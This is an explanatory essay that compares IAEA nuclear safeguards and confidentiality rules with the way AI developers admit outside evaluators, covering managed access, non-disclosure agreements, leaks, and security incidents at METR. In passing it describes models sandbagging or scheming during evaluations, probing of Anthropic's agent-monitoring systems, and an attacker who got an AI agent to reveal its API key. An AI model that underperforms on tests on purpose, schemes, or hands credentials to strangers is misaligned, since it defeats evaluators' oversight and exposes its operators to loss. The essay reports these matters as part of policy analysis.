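# IAEA safeguards as a model for verifying AI developers' safety claims without exposing their secrets

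## What inspectors and evaluators check, and what the inspected party wants to keep secret

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. Since 1957 it has promoted the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checked that states do not use it for weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Most states accept them because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Every other state in the treaty promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and places all its nuclear material in peaceful use under safeguards. According to the IAEA (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives totals for 2025 of nearly 3,000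 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals.

Companies that build the most capable AI models have also started to let outsiders check them, by agreement with the company rather than under a treaty. Both nuclear operators and AI developers have legitimate reasons to keep secrets. A uranium enrichment plant may use a process that competitors, or a government that wants a bomb, would like to copy. An AI developer has a file of model weights, and anyone who steals it gets the whole product.

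### What a state declares

The standard contract between a state and the IAEA is the comprehensive safeguards agreement. Its model text, INFCIRC/153, dates from 1972, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints it. The agreement aims for the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use for weapons or for unknown purposes. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out.

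The state first gives the IAEA design information about each nuclear facility. This covers the facility's purpose, capacity and location, the layout of important equipment, the route nuclear material takes through the facility, and the operator's methods of measuring that material. For a new facility, the state provides this information as early as possible before nuclear material arrives. The IAEA uses it to divide the facility into material balance areas, which are zones where it can account for the material present and the material moving in or out, and to choose where to measure.

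Then come the accounts. The state sends an initial report on all its nuclear material. After that it reports every change in inventory within 30 days of the end of the month, and it sends a full balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. The arithmetic is ordinary bookkeeping:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock as measured

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. The books should show 520 kg. If the staff measure everything and find 519.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. The difference may come from errors in scales and laboratory assays, or from material stuck in pipes. The IAEA's technical conclusion for each area therefore gives the missing amount with its limits of accuracy. If those limits are plus or minus 1 kg, the missing 0.8 kg does not establish a theft, and even a perfect balance would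 not rule out a theft of half a kilogram.

### How inspectors check the declaration

Up to this point the IAEA has only the state's word, so the agreement provides for independent measurements and observations. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, measure material with their own instruments, and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also visit the plant to verify that it matches its design information. When a state refuses this step, the other checks have little basis. For example, CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant in Iran that inspectors had not entered, and whose plans they had not seen, by November 2026.

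The IAEA's glossary lists tricks that inspectors have to expect, including falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, and material borrowed from another plant for the length of an inspection. Inspectors can detect the dummies by measuring them. Borrowing is harder to catch because the borrowed material is genuine but gets counted twice, once at each plant.

The IAEA calls its use of seals and cameras "containment and surveillance". Containment is a structure, such as a wall, container or tank, that prevents anyone from reaching or moving the material unnoticed. Surveillance means collecting information through inspectors' own observation or recording devices. A seal joins the movable parts of the containment so that nobody can open it without leaving a trace. Some seals are loops of wire with a unique marking, and others contain a battery-powered circuit that logs each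 opening. The IAEA also uses unattended monitors, such as the radiation detectors that count spent fuel bundles as they leave certain reactors. Together these devices preserve what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, so an inspector who measured a container in March and finds its seal intact in September does not need to measure it again. If a seal is broken, inspectors measure the material to find out whether any is missing.

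### What the Additional Protocol adds

These checks concern material that the state has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme despite having a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The discovery of that programme, and later events in North Korea, convinced the IAEA that it also had to look for what states had not declared. It responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement based on its *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997). By mid-2025, 144 states had one in force, according to the IAEA (2025).

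A state with an Additional Protocol declares far more than its uranium and plutonium. It describes its fuel-cycle research, even when no nuclear material is involved, and explains the use of every building on a nuclear site, with a map. It also reports who makes centrifuge parts, what its uranium mines can produce, which listed equipment it exports, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Inspectors may visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. They may visit selectively or to resolve a particular question or inconsistency, but they are not allowed to routinely check everything.

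Inspectors may also take environmental samples, commonly by wiping a surface with ultraclean cloth. A laboratory can then examine single particles about a micrometre across and work out what material people handled there, including in the past. These samples are harder to fake than any paper declaration, but it is also hard to limit what the laboratory learns from them, which may include parts of a plant's history that nobody had asked about.

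With both agreements in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, compared the records of the two systems. He found that the older one repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, while the combination with the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure. A secret plant that nobody has found would not appear in that record. Still, the difference between the two is large, and it came from giving inspectors more information and access to more places.

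### What an AI developer claims, and who checks it

An AI model's behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. The training methods are the choice of data, the algorithms, and the order and settings of the training stages. A rival who knew these methods could produce a comparable model without the weights.

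Developers make safety claims about these models, meaning checkable statements about what a model can do, how it behaves, how well its protections work, or what the company does. (Developers often call protections such as filters and trained refusals "safeguards", but they are closer to a plant's locks than to the IAEA's inspections.) Anthropic made an ambitious safety claim in its February 2026 risk report, arguing that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, poses a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument.

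A handful of organisations do most of this work. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. These organisations specialise. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the developer did not intend).

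How much these evaluators can find out depends on their access. With the minimum, black-box access, they type in prompts and read the answers, much as a customer does, but can't see the model's weights or internal workings. This can show that a model will do something, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can't, because the model may have refused or deliberately underperformed on the test, which evaluators call sandbagging.

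So developers sometimes give more. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several kinds of extra access, which the company granted for particular tests:

- early versions of a model, before release
- models with fewer protections, including "helpful-only" models that answer any request, harmful ones included
- the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and where sandbagging may be visible when the answer alone would not give it away

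Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models to the public, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain them to be dangerous in biology or hacking. It ran the experiments itself, because few outside the large laboratories have the equipment, and asked external assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. Their criticisms changed the final procedure. This kind of review can find a bad method, but the assessors depend on the developer for the data, much like an inspector who audits a nuclear facility's books without weighing the uranium.

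### Three kinds of secret and four unwelcome readers

The Additional Protocol allows a state to ask for managed access, an arrangement that keeps specified secrets from inspectors. The permissible reasons are to prevent the spread of "proliferation sensitive information", to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect commercial information. This list also works rather well for classifying an AI developer's secrets, though it was not written with software in mind.

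| Kind of secret | At a nuclear site | At an AI developer | Who must not learn it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial | A process step that competitors could copy | Training methods, unreleased models, customers | Rivals, and the verifier where the question does not require it |
| Security-sensitive | Guarding arrangements and weak points | Defences around the weights, flaws in internal monitoring | Thieves and saboteurs, and therefore the public |
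| Dangerous in the wrong hands | Centrifuge and weapon designs | Weights, helpful-only models, answers that explain how to cause mass harm | Anyone who might use it, which at a nuclear site can include the verifier |

Commercial secrets are the most familiar kind. INFCIRC/153 lets a state request a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information, so that the IAEA can account for the nuclear material entering and leaving without a description of the step itself. OpenAI's contracts with its testers define confidential information more broadly, to include the company's programming techniques, suppliers and research. They also cover the outputs of unreleased models, so a tester's own results can be confidential, at least until the model is public.

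Security secrets are awkward because a verifier can create new ones. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Until Anthropic fixes them, a list of these vulnerabilities is more useful to an intruder than most of the company's own documents.

Nuclear inspectors and AI evaluators differ in the access they need to dangerous knowledge. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five nuclear-weapon states from helping others develop a bomb, and the IAEA's model protocol makes any extra inspection measures in those states subject to that duty, so international inspectors must not learn how a weapon works. AI evaluators often have to see dangerous information because it is what they are testing. Someone who tests whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen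 has to read the guidance, and OpenAI gave biology experts a helpful-only model for that purpose.

Some objects, such as model weights, fall into every row of the table. Weights are a commercial asset, a target for thieves and a hazard if they spread. A developer may refuse to hand them over for any of these reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For instance, a promise not to work for competitors does not prevent theft.

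In most AI evaluations, developers mainly fear that their secrets will pass from the evaluator to someone else. An evaluator's employee may move to a competitor, an intruder may get into the evaluator's computers, or a published report may give away a detail. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought. Each company would presumably object more to the other three learning what METR saw of its models than to METR seeing it.

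Baker considers the related worry that users of AI chips will resist inspections under a future treaty for fear of exposing data and software to spies and saboteurs. He thinks this fear is manageable if engineers develop inspection methods that protect privacy. He also points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. These disclosures are evidence that governments will give up some secrecy in exchange for assurance. But disclosing a location gives away less than exposing a model's weights, which a thief can copy without removing the original.

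### Enough to justify a conclusion, and little else

A verifier must therefore learn enough to justify a conclusion and as little else as possible. The nuclear texts include both requirements. INFCIRC/153 limits the IAEA to "the minimum amount of information and data" that it needs to do its job. Under the Additional Protocol, managed access must not prevent inspectors from doing what is needed for "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is going on.

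Information containment here means any rule or device that limits what a verifier learns, where the information stays or who else receives it. It differs from the IAEA's "containment and surveillance", in which containment holds nuclear material in place and surveillance adds to what inspectors know. The same device can provide both surveillance and information containment. A camera in a fuel store gives inspectors pictures of the store, and its encryption lets only authorised IAEA staff read them.

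How much access a verifier needs depends on the claim. To confirm that no declared plutonium has left a store, an inspector needs the accounts, some measurements and an intact seal. To confirm that a whole country has no secret programme, the IAEA needed maps, research plans, export records and the right to visit at short notice. AI claims vary in the same way. An evaluator can confirm that a model answers a set of dangerous questions by asking them. Anthropic's claim about automated research required much more. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists among its evidence five passages that the public version of the risk report leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could read those passages although the public could not, which is often the easiest compromise.

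Sometimes the agreed checks are too limited to support a conclusion. States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual inspection rules, and some of these protocols still use an old text that severely restricts the IAEA. For 2024, the IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 had the old text, and the IAEA reported, without accusing them of anything, that it could no longer draw a conclusion about them under those limits.

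## The duty of confidentiality and how well it has been kept

A verifier will learn some secrets no matter what other rules are in place, and their owner then depends on the verifier to keep them. An inspector who has walked through an enrichment plant, for example, can't forget what is in it. The IAEA already owed confidentiality to the states it inspected before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and the texts that impose this duty have since become more detailed. AI evaluators owe it too, mostly under private contracts.

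### What the IAEA may pass on, and to whom

The oldest of these texts still in use is INFCIRC/66, from 1965. It is the model for agreements that cover particular plants or shipments instead of a whole country. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, have such agreements. Paragraph 13 of its current version requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It also forbids staff to disclose confidential information they learn through safeguards, except to the Director General and to colleagues the Director General has authorised to receive it because they need it for their safeguards duties.

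Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive agreements, applies to the organisation as a whole. The IAEA may not publish what it learns in a state, or pass it to any other state, organisation or person. It may give specific information to staff who need it for their safeguards work and to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states that supervises the IAEA, but only as far as the IAEA needs to do its job under the agreement. The Board may also publish summarised information about the nuclear material, if the states directly concerned agree. (For especially sensitive design information there is a further option, which is that inspectors read it at the plant and take no copy.)

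These rules partly reflect commercial rivalry. In a 1983 guide to its safeguards, the IAEA linked the rules to a fear that inspections would put industry in the inspected states at a disadvantage, since competitors in the nuclear-weapon states did not have to admit inspectors. According to Baker, Japan, which had a large nuclear industry to protect, pressed for especially strict rules on disclosure. An AI developer that admits outside evaluators while a rival does not has the same reason to insist on strict confidentiality terms.

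Paragraphs 5 and 13 contain no procedure for handling breaches of confidentiality. Article 15 of the IAEA's model Additional Protocol, written three decades after INFCIRC/66, requires one. The IAEA must maintain a "stringent regime" that includes general rules for handling confidential information, conditions of employment that protect it, and procedures for breaches and alleged breaches. The Board must approve this regime and review it periodically. Covering alleged breaches is useful because an owner who suspects a leak can rarely prove one, but the article sets no penalties.

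### A state's right to refuse an inspector

A state can also control who learns its secrets. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA needs the state's consent before it assigns an inspector there. The state may also object later, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. Under the Additional Protocol, the state is instead taken to have accepted an official whom the Board has approved unless it rejects that official within three months. The protocol doesn't require the state to give a reason.

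States have freely used their right to refuse inspectors. By 1983 some had refused inspectors of particular nationalities and others had tried to limit the total number. The IAEA complained that these restrictions made it harder to deploy its fairly small staff. Under the agreements, the Director General can refer repeated refusals to the Board if they impede inspections, but no Director General had done so by 1983. The IAEA preferred persuasion, with mixed results. As a precaution, it did not send inspectors to their own countries, and it sent at least two inspectors of different nationalities to the more important plants. This would have made it difficult for a single government to use a visit for its own purposes.

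In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, including enrichment experts. They made up about a third of the core group with the most experience in Iran. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, conceded that the agreement formally permitted this but said it seriously affected the IAEA's work. The right to reject inspectors exists so that states can keep out people they distrust, but states can use it just as easily to exclude skilled inspectors.

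An AI developer has a wider veto than a state has over IAEA inspectors, because it usually decides whether to invite anyone. If it dislikes an evaluator's last report, it can choose another evaluator for the next model, and the first has no board to appeal to. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, provides an exception. When the European Commission evaluates a general-purpose model under the Act, it may appoint independent experts of its own choosing.

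### What binds an AI evaluator

Most evaluators work under a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that defines the confidential information, limits what the recipient may use it for and who else may see it, and usually requires the recipient to return or destroy it at the end. It normally exempts information that is already public or that a court orders the recipient to hand over. The developer also needs the agreement because trade secret law in the United States and Europe protects only owners who take reasonable steps to keep their secrets. A company that showed its training methods to outsiders without one might weaken its claim against anyone who later stole them.

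If the evaluator breaks the agreement, the developer can ask a court for damages or for an order that stops further disclosure. Neither helps much after a serious leak. METR (2026) reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, which is a lot for a nonprofit evaluator but very little compared with the value of a leading model. The contract also binds only the people who signed it, not a thief who steals the secrets or a newspaper that publishes them.

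Public authorities have a statutory duty instead. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others involved in applying the law to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the data they strictly need, which is close to the "minimum amount" rule in INFCIRC/153. They must also delete the data once it has served its purpose. The IAEA, by contrast, keeps historical archives that McIntosh and Burr, in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* (2015), put at 5,574 linear metres of records. Old records help inspectors compare this year's declaration with one from twenty years ago, but any record that is kept could also be stolen.

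Article 78 does not directly cover evaluators hired by the developer. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to choose outside evaluators who have suitable information security and have agreed to protect commercial secrets. In practice, that again means a non-disclosure agreement.

Contracts and statutes give little guidance on how to avoid accidental disclosures in casual conversation, so evaluators write rules for their own staff. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may discuss it or see its output, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". They use the codename even when both speakers know which model it is, and call the company "playful-panda lab". New employees practise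 deflecting awkward questions in a live mock questioning.

METR lists mistakes that are easy to make, and few of them look like leaks. The name of a calendar event may appear on the display outside a meeting room. A bet on a public prediction market can reveal what the bettor knows. If an employee truthfully says that METR has no access to a certain model, a refusal to answer the next such question will sound like a yes. METR logs slips and near misses and reviews them.

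### Who enforces the duty

| Source of the duty | Who must keep quiet | Who acts on a breach | What a breach can cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA agreements | The IAEA and its staff | The Director General, under rules the Board approves | The employee's job, and some of the IAEA's welcome in the state |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, national authorities and others who apply the law | Their employers and the courts | Discipline, and compensation for the injured company |
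| Non-disclosure agreement | The evaluator | The developer, through a court | Damages, a court order and the loss of future access |
| An evaluator's staff rules | Its employees | The evaluator | A review of the slip, or presumably the job in a bad case |

IAEA officials have legal immunity for what they do in their official capacity, much as diplomats do, so a company harmed by an inspector can't sue the inspector unless the Director General waives the immunity. This leaves the IAEA to judge its own staff, but it also prevents a government with something to hide from silencing an inspector with a lawsuit.

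AI evaluators have the opposite problem, because the developer wrote the contract, decides whether to enforce it, and is also the subject of the evaluator's findings. Even without a threat from the company, a small organisation that wants to publish an unwelcome result has to consider whether the company's lawyers will call some detail in it confidential. Such agreements often also let the developer review a report before publication. American trade secret law protects people who report a suspected crime in confidence to the government or to a lawyer. That helps an evaluator who finds lawbreaking, but a developer may build a dangerous model without breaking any law.

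### A clean record, by the IAEA's own account

Baker quotes the IAEA's claim that, despite the very large quantity of safeguards information it had handled since 1970, "there has not been any substantiated case of such a disclosure", and no government under safeguards had complained of one. He cites *The Evolution of IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1998), the agency's history of its own system.

There is some reason to believe the claim. In 1982 the IAEA carried out almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities, and its computer processed some 655,000 items of information. Countries such as Japan had a strong motive to complain if a competitor started using their process, and they could do so through the Board. If inspectors had routinely sold industrial secrets, somebody would probably have noticed within 28 years. The worst known leak of enrichment technology in that period came from inside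 the industry. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco.

The claim is weaker evidence about quiet leaks, because an owner can only complain about a disclosure that comes to light, and a competent spy would hide it. If owners discover one leak in twenty, there is a slightly better than even chance that thirteen leaks would all go undiscovered, and the IAEA could then truthfully report a clean record.

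One case suggests that a leak can stay out of public view for over fifteen years. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the mid-2000s and that senior officials had used them to prepare their answers to inspectors. The evidence came from an archive that Israeli agents stole from Tehran in 2018. The leak occurred after the IAEA made its claim, so it does not refute that claim.

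Most of the rules protect the inspected state's information from everyone else, but in this case the verifier's own questions and suspicions had apparently reached the inspected state. For an AI evaluator, the equivalent would be a developer obtaining the private test questions before the test.

The word "substantiated" is another difficulty, because outsiders have little chance to substantiate anything. McIntosh and Burr found that the records of the IAEA's safeguards department, even those from the 1960s, were closed to researchers, and that the IAEA had no regular procedure for declassifying them. For records less than 30 years old, a researcher needed the consent of the Director General and of the government concerned. Historians went instead to the United States National Archives, where they could read some Board minutes that were closed in Vienna.

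The same report mentions a few small disclosures that nobody would record as breaches. Henry Sokolski, who runs a nonproliferation policy centre in Washington, recalled that someone had shown him a nonpublic report on how often the IAEA's cameras in one country were out of order. Researchers had also obtained internal policy papers unofficially. As far as is known, these disclosures hurt no one, but they suggest that the formal count of zero breaches leaves out some informal sharing.

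Carlson, Bragin and colleagues (1999), Australian safeguards officials, doubted for a related reason whether traditional confidentiality still suited the system. They argued that safeguards can't build confidence unless all states understand how the IAEA reaches its conclusions. The same applies to the IAEA's record on secrecy, because the files needed to check whether it has kept its promise of confidentiality are among those it has promised to keep confidential.

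### Leaked reports and a stolen address list

The claim's second half, about complaints, is out of date. Iran has complained for years, and it is right that the IAEA's confidential reports about it often reach journalists. McIntosh and Burr describe a report from February 2015 that leaked weeks before its official release. SpaceWar's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*, an AFP story from June 2026, quotes another. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) carries an Associated Press account of a third, which Associated Press reporters saw on 13 November, the day it went to member states.

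Two days later Iran's foreign ministry blamed pressure from the United States and Europe, and called the leaks a deliberate flaw in how the IAEA is run, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). The timing fits a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that a member state leaked the report. The IAEA distributes Board papers to its member states, so well over a hundred governments are able to pass them on. In a 1996 proposal that McIntosh and Burr obtained, the IAEA's secretariat noted that governments handled its documents under their own national rules and no doubt with different degrees of strictness. The IAEA can do little to a delegation that leaks, though it can discipline its own employees.

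Governments also leak material that may never have come from an inspection. In November 2012 the Associated Press published a document about Iran's alleged weapons research, provided by officials of a country critical of Iran's programme. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, refused to confirm or deny that the agency knew of the document. Carnegie Endowment (2012) agreed with his refusal and saw the episode as a reason for the IAEA to manage third-party information carefully. METR's staff follow much the same rule of neither confirming nor denying when asked which models they have seen.

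That same month, a group called Parastoo posted the contact details of more than a hundred experts who had worked with the IAEA and urged them to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. The IAEA confirmed that the data came from an old server it had shut down some time before. The theft of these contact details is no evidence that anyone had reached inspection data. It was still unpleasant for the experts, because several Iranian nuclear scientists had been assassinated in the preceding years and a public list of names could look like a list of targets.

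### When an inspection really was a cover for spying

The best-documented case of espionage through international inspections involved the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) rather than the IAEA. The Security Council created UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM depended on experts and equipment lent by governments. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that, for three years and without UNSCOM's knowledge, American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in its teams to listen to the Iraqi military.

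A duty of confidentiality could not have prevented this, because the equipment would have gone on transmitting even if UNSCOM's staff had kept every secret they were told. By the time the story appeared, the inspectors had left Iraq. At the end of 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. The IAEA's inspectors are likewise its own employees, and its Statute forbids them to take instructions from any government. These arrangements protect against divided loyalties but are less useful against equipment that has been tampered with.

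Iran's accusations of spying are easier to credit with this history in mind, but the public evidence for them is thin. They vary a good deal in seriousness:

- Fereydoun Abbasi, a former head of Iran's nuclear organisation, was the most careful. According to The Washington Institute, he did not call inspectors spies but said that the IAEA failed to keep data secure, and that this had led to sabotage.
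- Reza Najafi, an Iranian envoy to the IAEA, went further after a leak to Western media. He said that it confirmed Iran's concern about spying at the IAEA, as reported in Tasnim's *Envoy Regrets IAEA's Failure to Protect Classified Info on Iran's Nuclear Case*.
- In 2019 Iran stopped an inspector at the entrance to a plant and said she was carrying suspicious material. Press TV's *Iran views IAEA inspector's possession of suspicious material as 'industrial sabotage'* (2019) reports the charge. The IAEA replied that, on the information available to it, it did not agree with Iran's description of the incident.
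- An Iranian politician named Nabavian said that Iran had found spying chips in inspectors' shoes, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

The accusations became more serious after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and again from February 2026. In September 2026 Iran said that confidentiality breaches at the IAEA had exposed sensitive information, which others had used to sabotage plants under safeguards (IRNA, *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage*, 2026). In November the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, accused Grossi personally of passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026).

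To prove the sabotage claim, Iran would have to show that the attackers used something they could have learned only from the IAEA, which is hard when the attackers also have satellites and spies. Nabavian himself suggested, in the interview about the shoes, that outsiders usually find Iran's facilities through American satellites or security agencies. It would be equally hard for the IAEA to prove that nothing leaked. In May 2025 the IAEA in turn accused Iran of collecting and analysing highly confidential IAEA documents. *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents* describes Iran's 19-page rebuttal.

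An unproven accusation can still do harm. The Washington Institute records Abbasi's argument that poor data security had forced Iran to scale down its cooperation. By November 2026 Iran was refusing even to discuss the return of inspectors, although it cited the threat of further attacks, not leaks.

### Two near misses at METR

The record on the AI side is much shorter, and a good part of it comes from METR's own account of its security incidents. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring and said that, as far as it could tell, the attackers had obtained no sensitive information in either.

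In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, which people could reach from the internet after a Google login. AI had written much of the application, and a bug in it disabled the login without warning. An attacker found the page and asked one of the agents for its API key, the password that lets a program use a company's models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use enormous amounts of computing, and because the developer had donated the credits, so no bill arrived. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive. METR's internal divisions are meant to limit access in this way.

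Those divisions worked less well in May. Somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, probably for money and perhaps to get access to unreleased models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. During the same period, a bug in METR's public website for viewing test transcripts exposed a database of unpublished results. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but staff had accidentally put some output from restricted models into it.

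The attackers had probed that part of the site but, as far as METR can tell, did not find the bug. METR took the site down when it learned of the campaign, then put it back a few days later with the bug still in place. An independent security researcher eventually found the bug and reported it for a reward.

METR deserves some credit for publishing this account, which is more detailed than anything the IAEA has released about its stolen address list. But METR was reporting on itself. It wrote the report with the help of a security firm it had hired, showed the text to several AI companies before publication, and made minor changes to the wording. The evidence that nothing sensitive leaked consists mainly of logs, and METR says its logging needed improvement.

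In both incidents, as at the IAEA in 2012, the trouble started on a computer outside the organisation's core systems that nobody had been watching closely. Nobody deliberately broke a promise of secrecy, so a stricter non-disclosure agreement would not have helped in any of these cases, though having fewer computers might have.

### What happened when Meta shared its weights

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta shared the weights only with researchers who applied, were approved and accepted a licence limiting them to noncommercial research. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which users download from one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but by then anyone could get the models.

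The LLaMA leak is a poor guide to how trained evaluators behave, because Meta was giving the models to a broad research community and most recipients were not testing them for safety under a confidential contract. It does show how quickly the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a one per cent chance of leaking a file, the file has a 95 per cent chance of staying secret with five recipients and about a 5 per cent chance with 300. Nobody can take back leaked weights, and they can be used immediately. Pakistan needed years of engineering and a good deal of imported equipment to use the centrifuge drawings Khan stole, whereas LLaMA worked as soon as the download finished, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

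Evaluators can do most of their current work without holding weights. METR's list of the sensitive material it handles includes keys to unreleased models, raw chains of thought and information about how companies train their models, but not weights. A thief who stole one of those keys could use the model until the developer cancelled the key, but could not take a copy of the model.

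## Keeping sensitive records on the inspected party's premises

Since the 1970s, the rules have let nuclear inspectors read the most sensitive papers at the plant and leave them there, so that the inspectors' agency has no copies to leak and a thief who breaks into its computers finds less to steal. AI developers have begun to bring evaluators into their offices partly for the same reason. But the evidence stays with the party that has the strongest motive to hide or change it.

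### Drawings that stay at the plant

Under paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153, a state that regards design information as particularly sensitive may ask the IAEA to examine it on the state's premises. The state need not send that information to Vienna, provided the IAEA can readily examine it again. For example, an enrichment company could send a general floor plan and keep the detailed drawings of its centrifuge halls in a safe on site for inspectors to read when they visit.

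The rule would be of little use to the IAEA if inspectors couldn't look at the records again. When they read a drawing before a plant opens, they don't yet know which details will matter. If they find an unexpected pipe three years later, they need to check the drawing itself because they won't remember it in enough detail.

Paragraph 8 covers only design information, so the state must still send its reports on nuclear material to the IAEA in Vienna. The operator's underlying records, such as weighing results and shipping papers, normally stay at the plant anyway, and the operator must keep them for at least five years.

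American operators submit their information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants and passes the information to the IAEA. Under the NRC's *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a regulation that dates from 1980, an operator may ask the NRC not to physically send a sensitive document to the IAEA. The operator must make the request when it submits the document, identify the relevant part and give a full statement of its reasons. The request can cover only information that the operator customarily holds in confidence.

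The regulation does not list acceptable reasons, but it mentions one legitimate concern, the owner's competitive position. The NRC weighs this against the United States' promise to cooperate with the IAEA, and also considers the IAEA's own duty to protect commercial secrets. An operator who writes only that a document is confidential therefore has a weak case, since the IAEA would have to keep it confidential too. Asking the NRC to keep the document from the public is a separate request and is not enough either.

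If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place where the document will remain available to the IAEA, which apparently doesn't have to be the operator's plant. The NRC can also withhold some information from the IAEA altogether if the safeguards agreements allow it. Paragraph 8 doesn't give states without nuclear weapons this option. The United States has more freedom because, as a nuclear-weapon state, it accepts safeguards voluntarily.

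### How inspectors trust a file they left behind

An inspector who returns after a year has to know that the drawings kept on site are the same ones a colleague read. One solution is to lock them in a cabinet under an IAEA seal. For decades the IAEA's usual seal was a small metal cap that enclosed the ends of a wire. Technicians recorded the random scratches inside each cap before an inspector used it. After an inspector removed the cap, technicians in Vienna compared its scratches with the record to check that nobody had substituted another cap.

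The seal does not, however, prevent changes to the plant. The operator's engineers need a working copy of the drawings, and they may revise it while the sealed copy stays the same.

Inspectors compare the drawings kept at the plant with the building itself, and repeat the comparison over the plant's life. An operator who replaced a drawing to hide a route for diverting uranium would also have to move the pipes, or hope that no inspector traced them. Few other records can be checked against something so large and hard to alter.

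The disadvantage for the IAEA is mostly delay. An analyst in Vienna who notices something odd in a satellite image can't check it against a drawing kept at the plant until a colleague travels there. If the state refuses the visit, the analyst has only whatever notes earlier inspectors made.

The IAEA needs other protections for the records it does hold or expects to collect. Its modern cameras encrypt each picture and add a digital signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the picture. Where the state permits it, the cameras send their pictures to the IAEA over a network. Article 14 of the Additional Protocol requires states to allow such transmission, with due regard for commercial secrets and sensitive design information. In Vienna, the IAEA keeps safeguards data on an internal network separate from its ordinary office systems.

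Other cameras store their pictures until someone collects them. According to IranWire, a news site that covers Iran, IAEA inspectors there removed the cameras' memory with an Iranian representative present. A state can withhold stored pictures by refusing to let inspectors collect the memory card, but it can't take back pictures that have already reached Vienna.

### The recordings Iran kept

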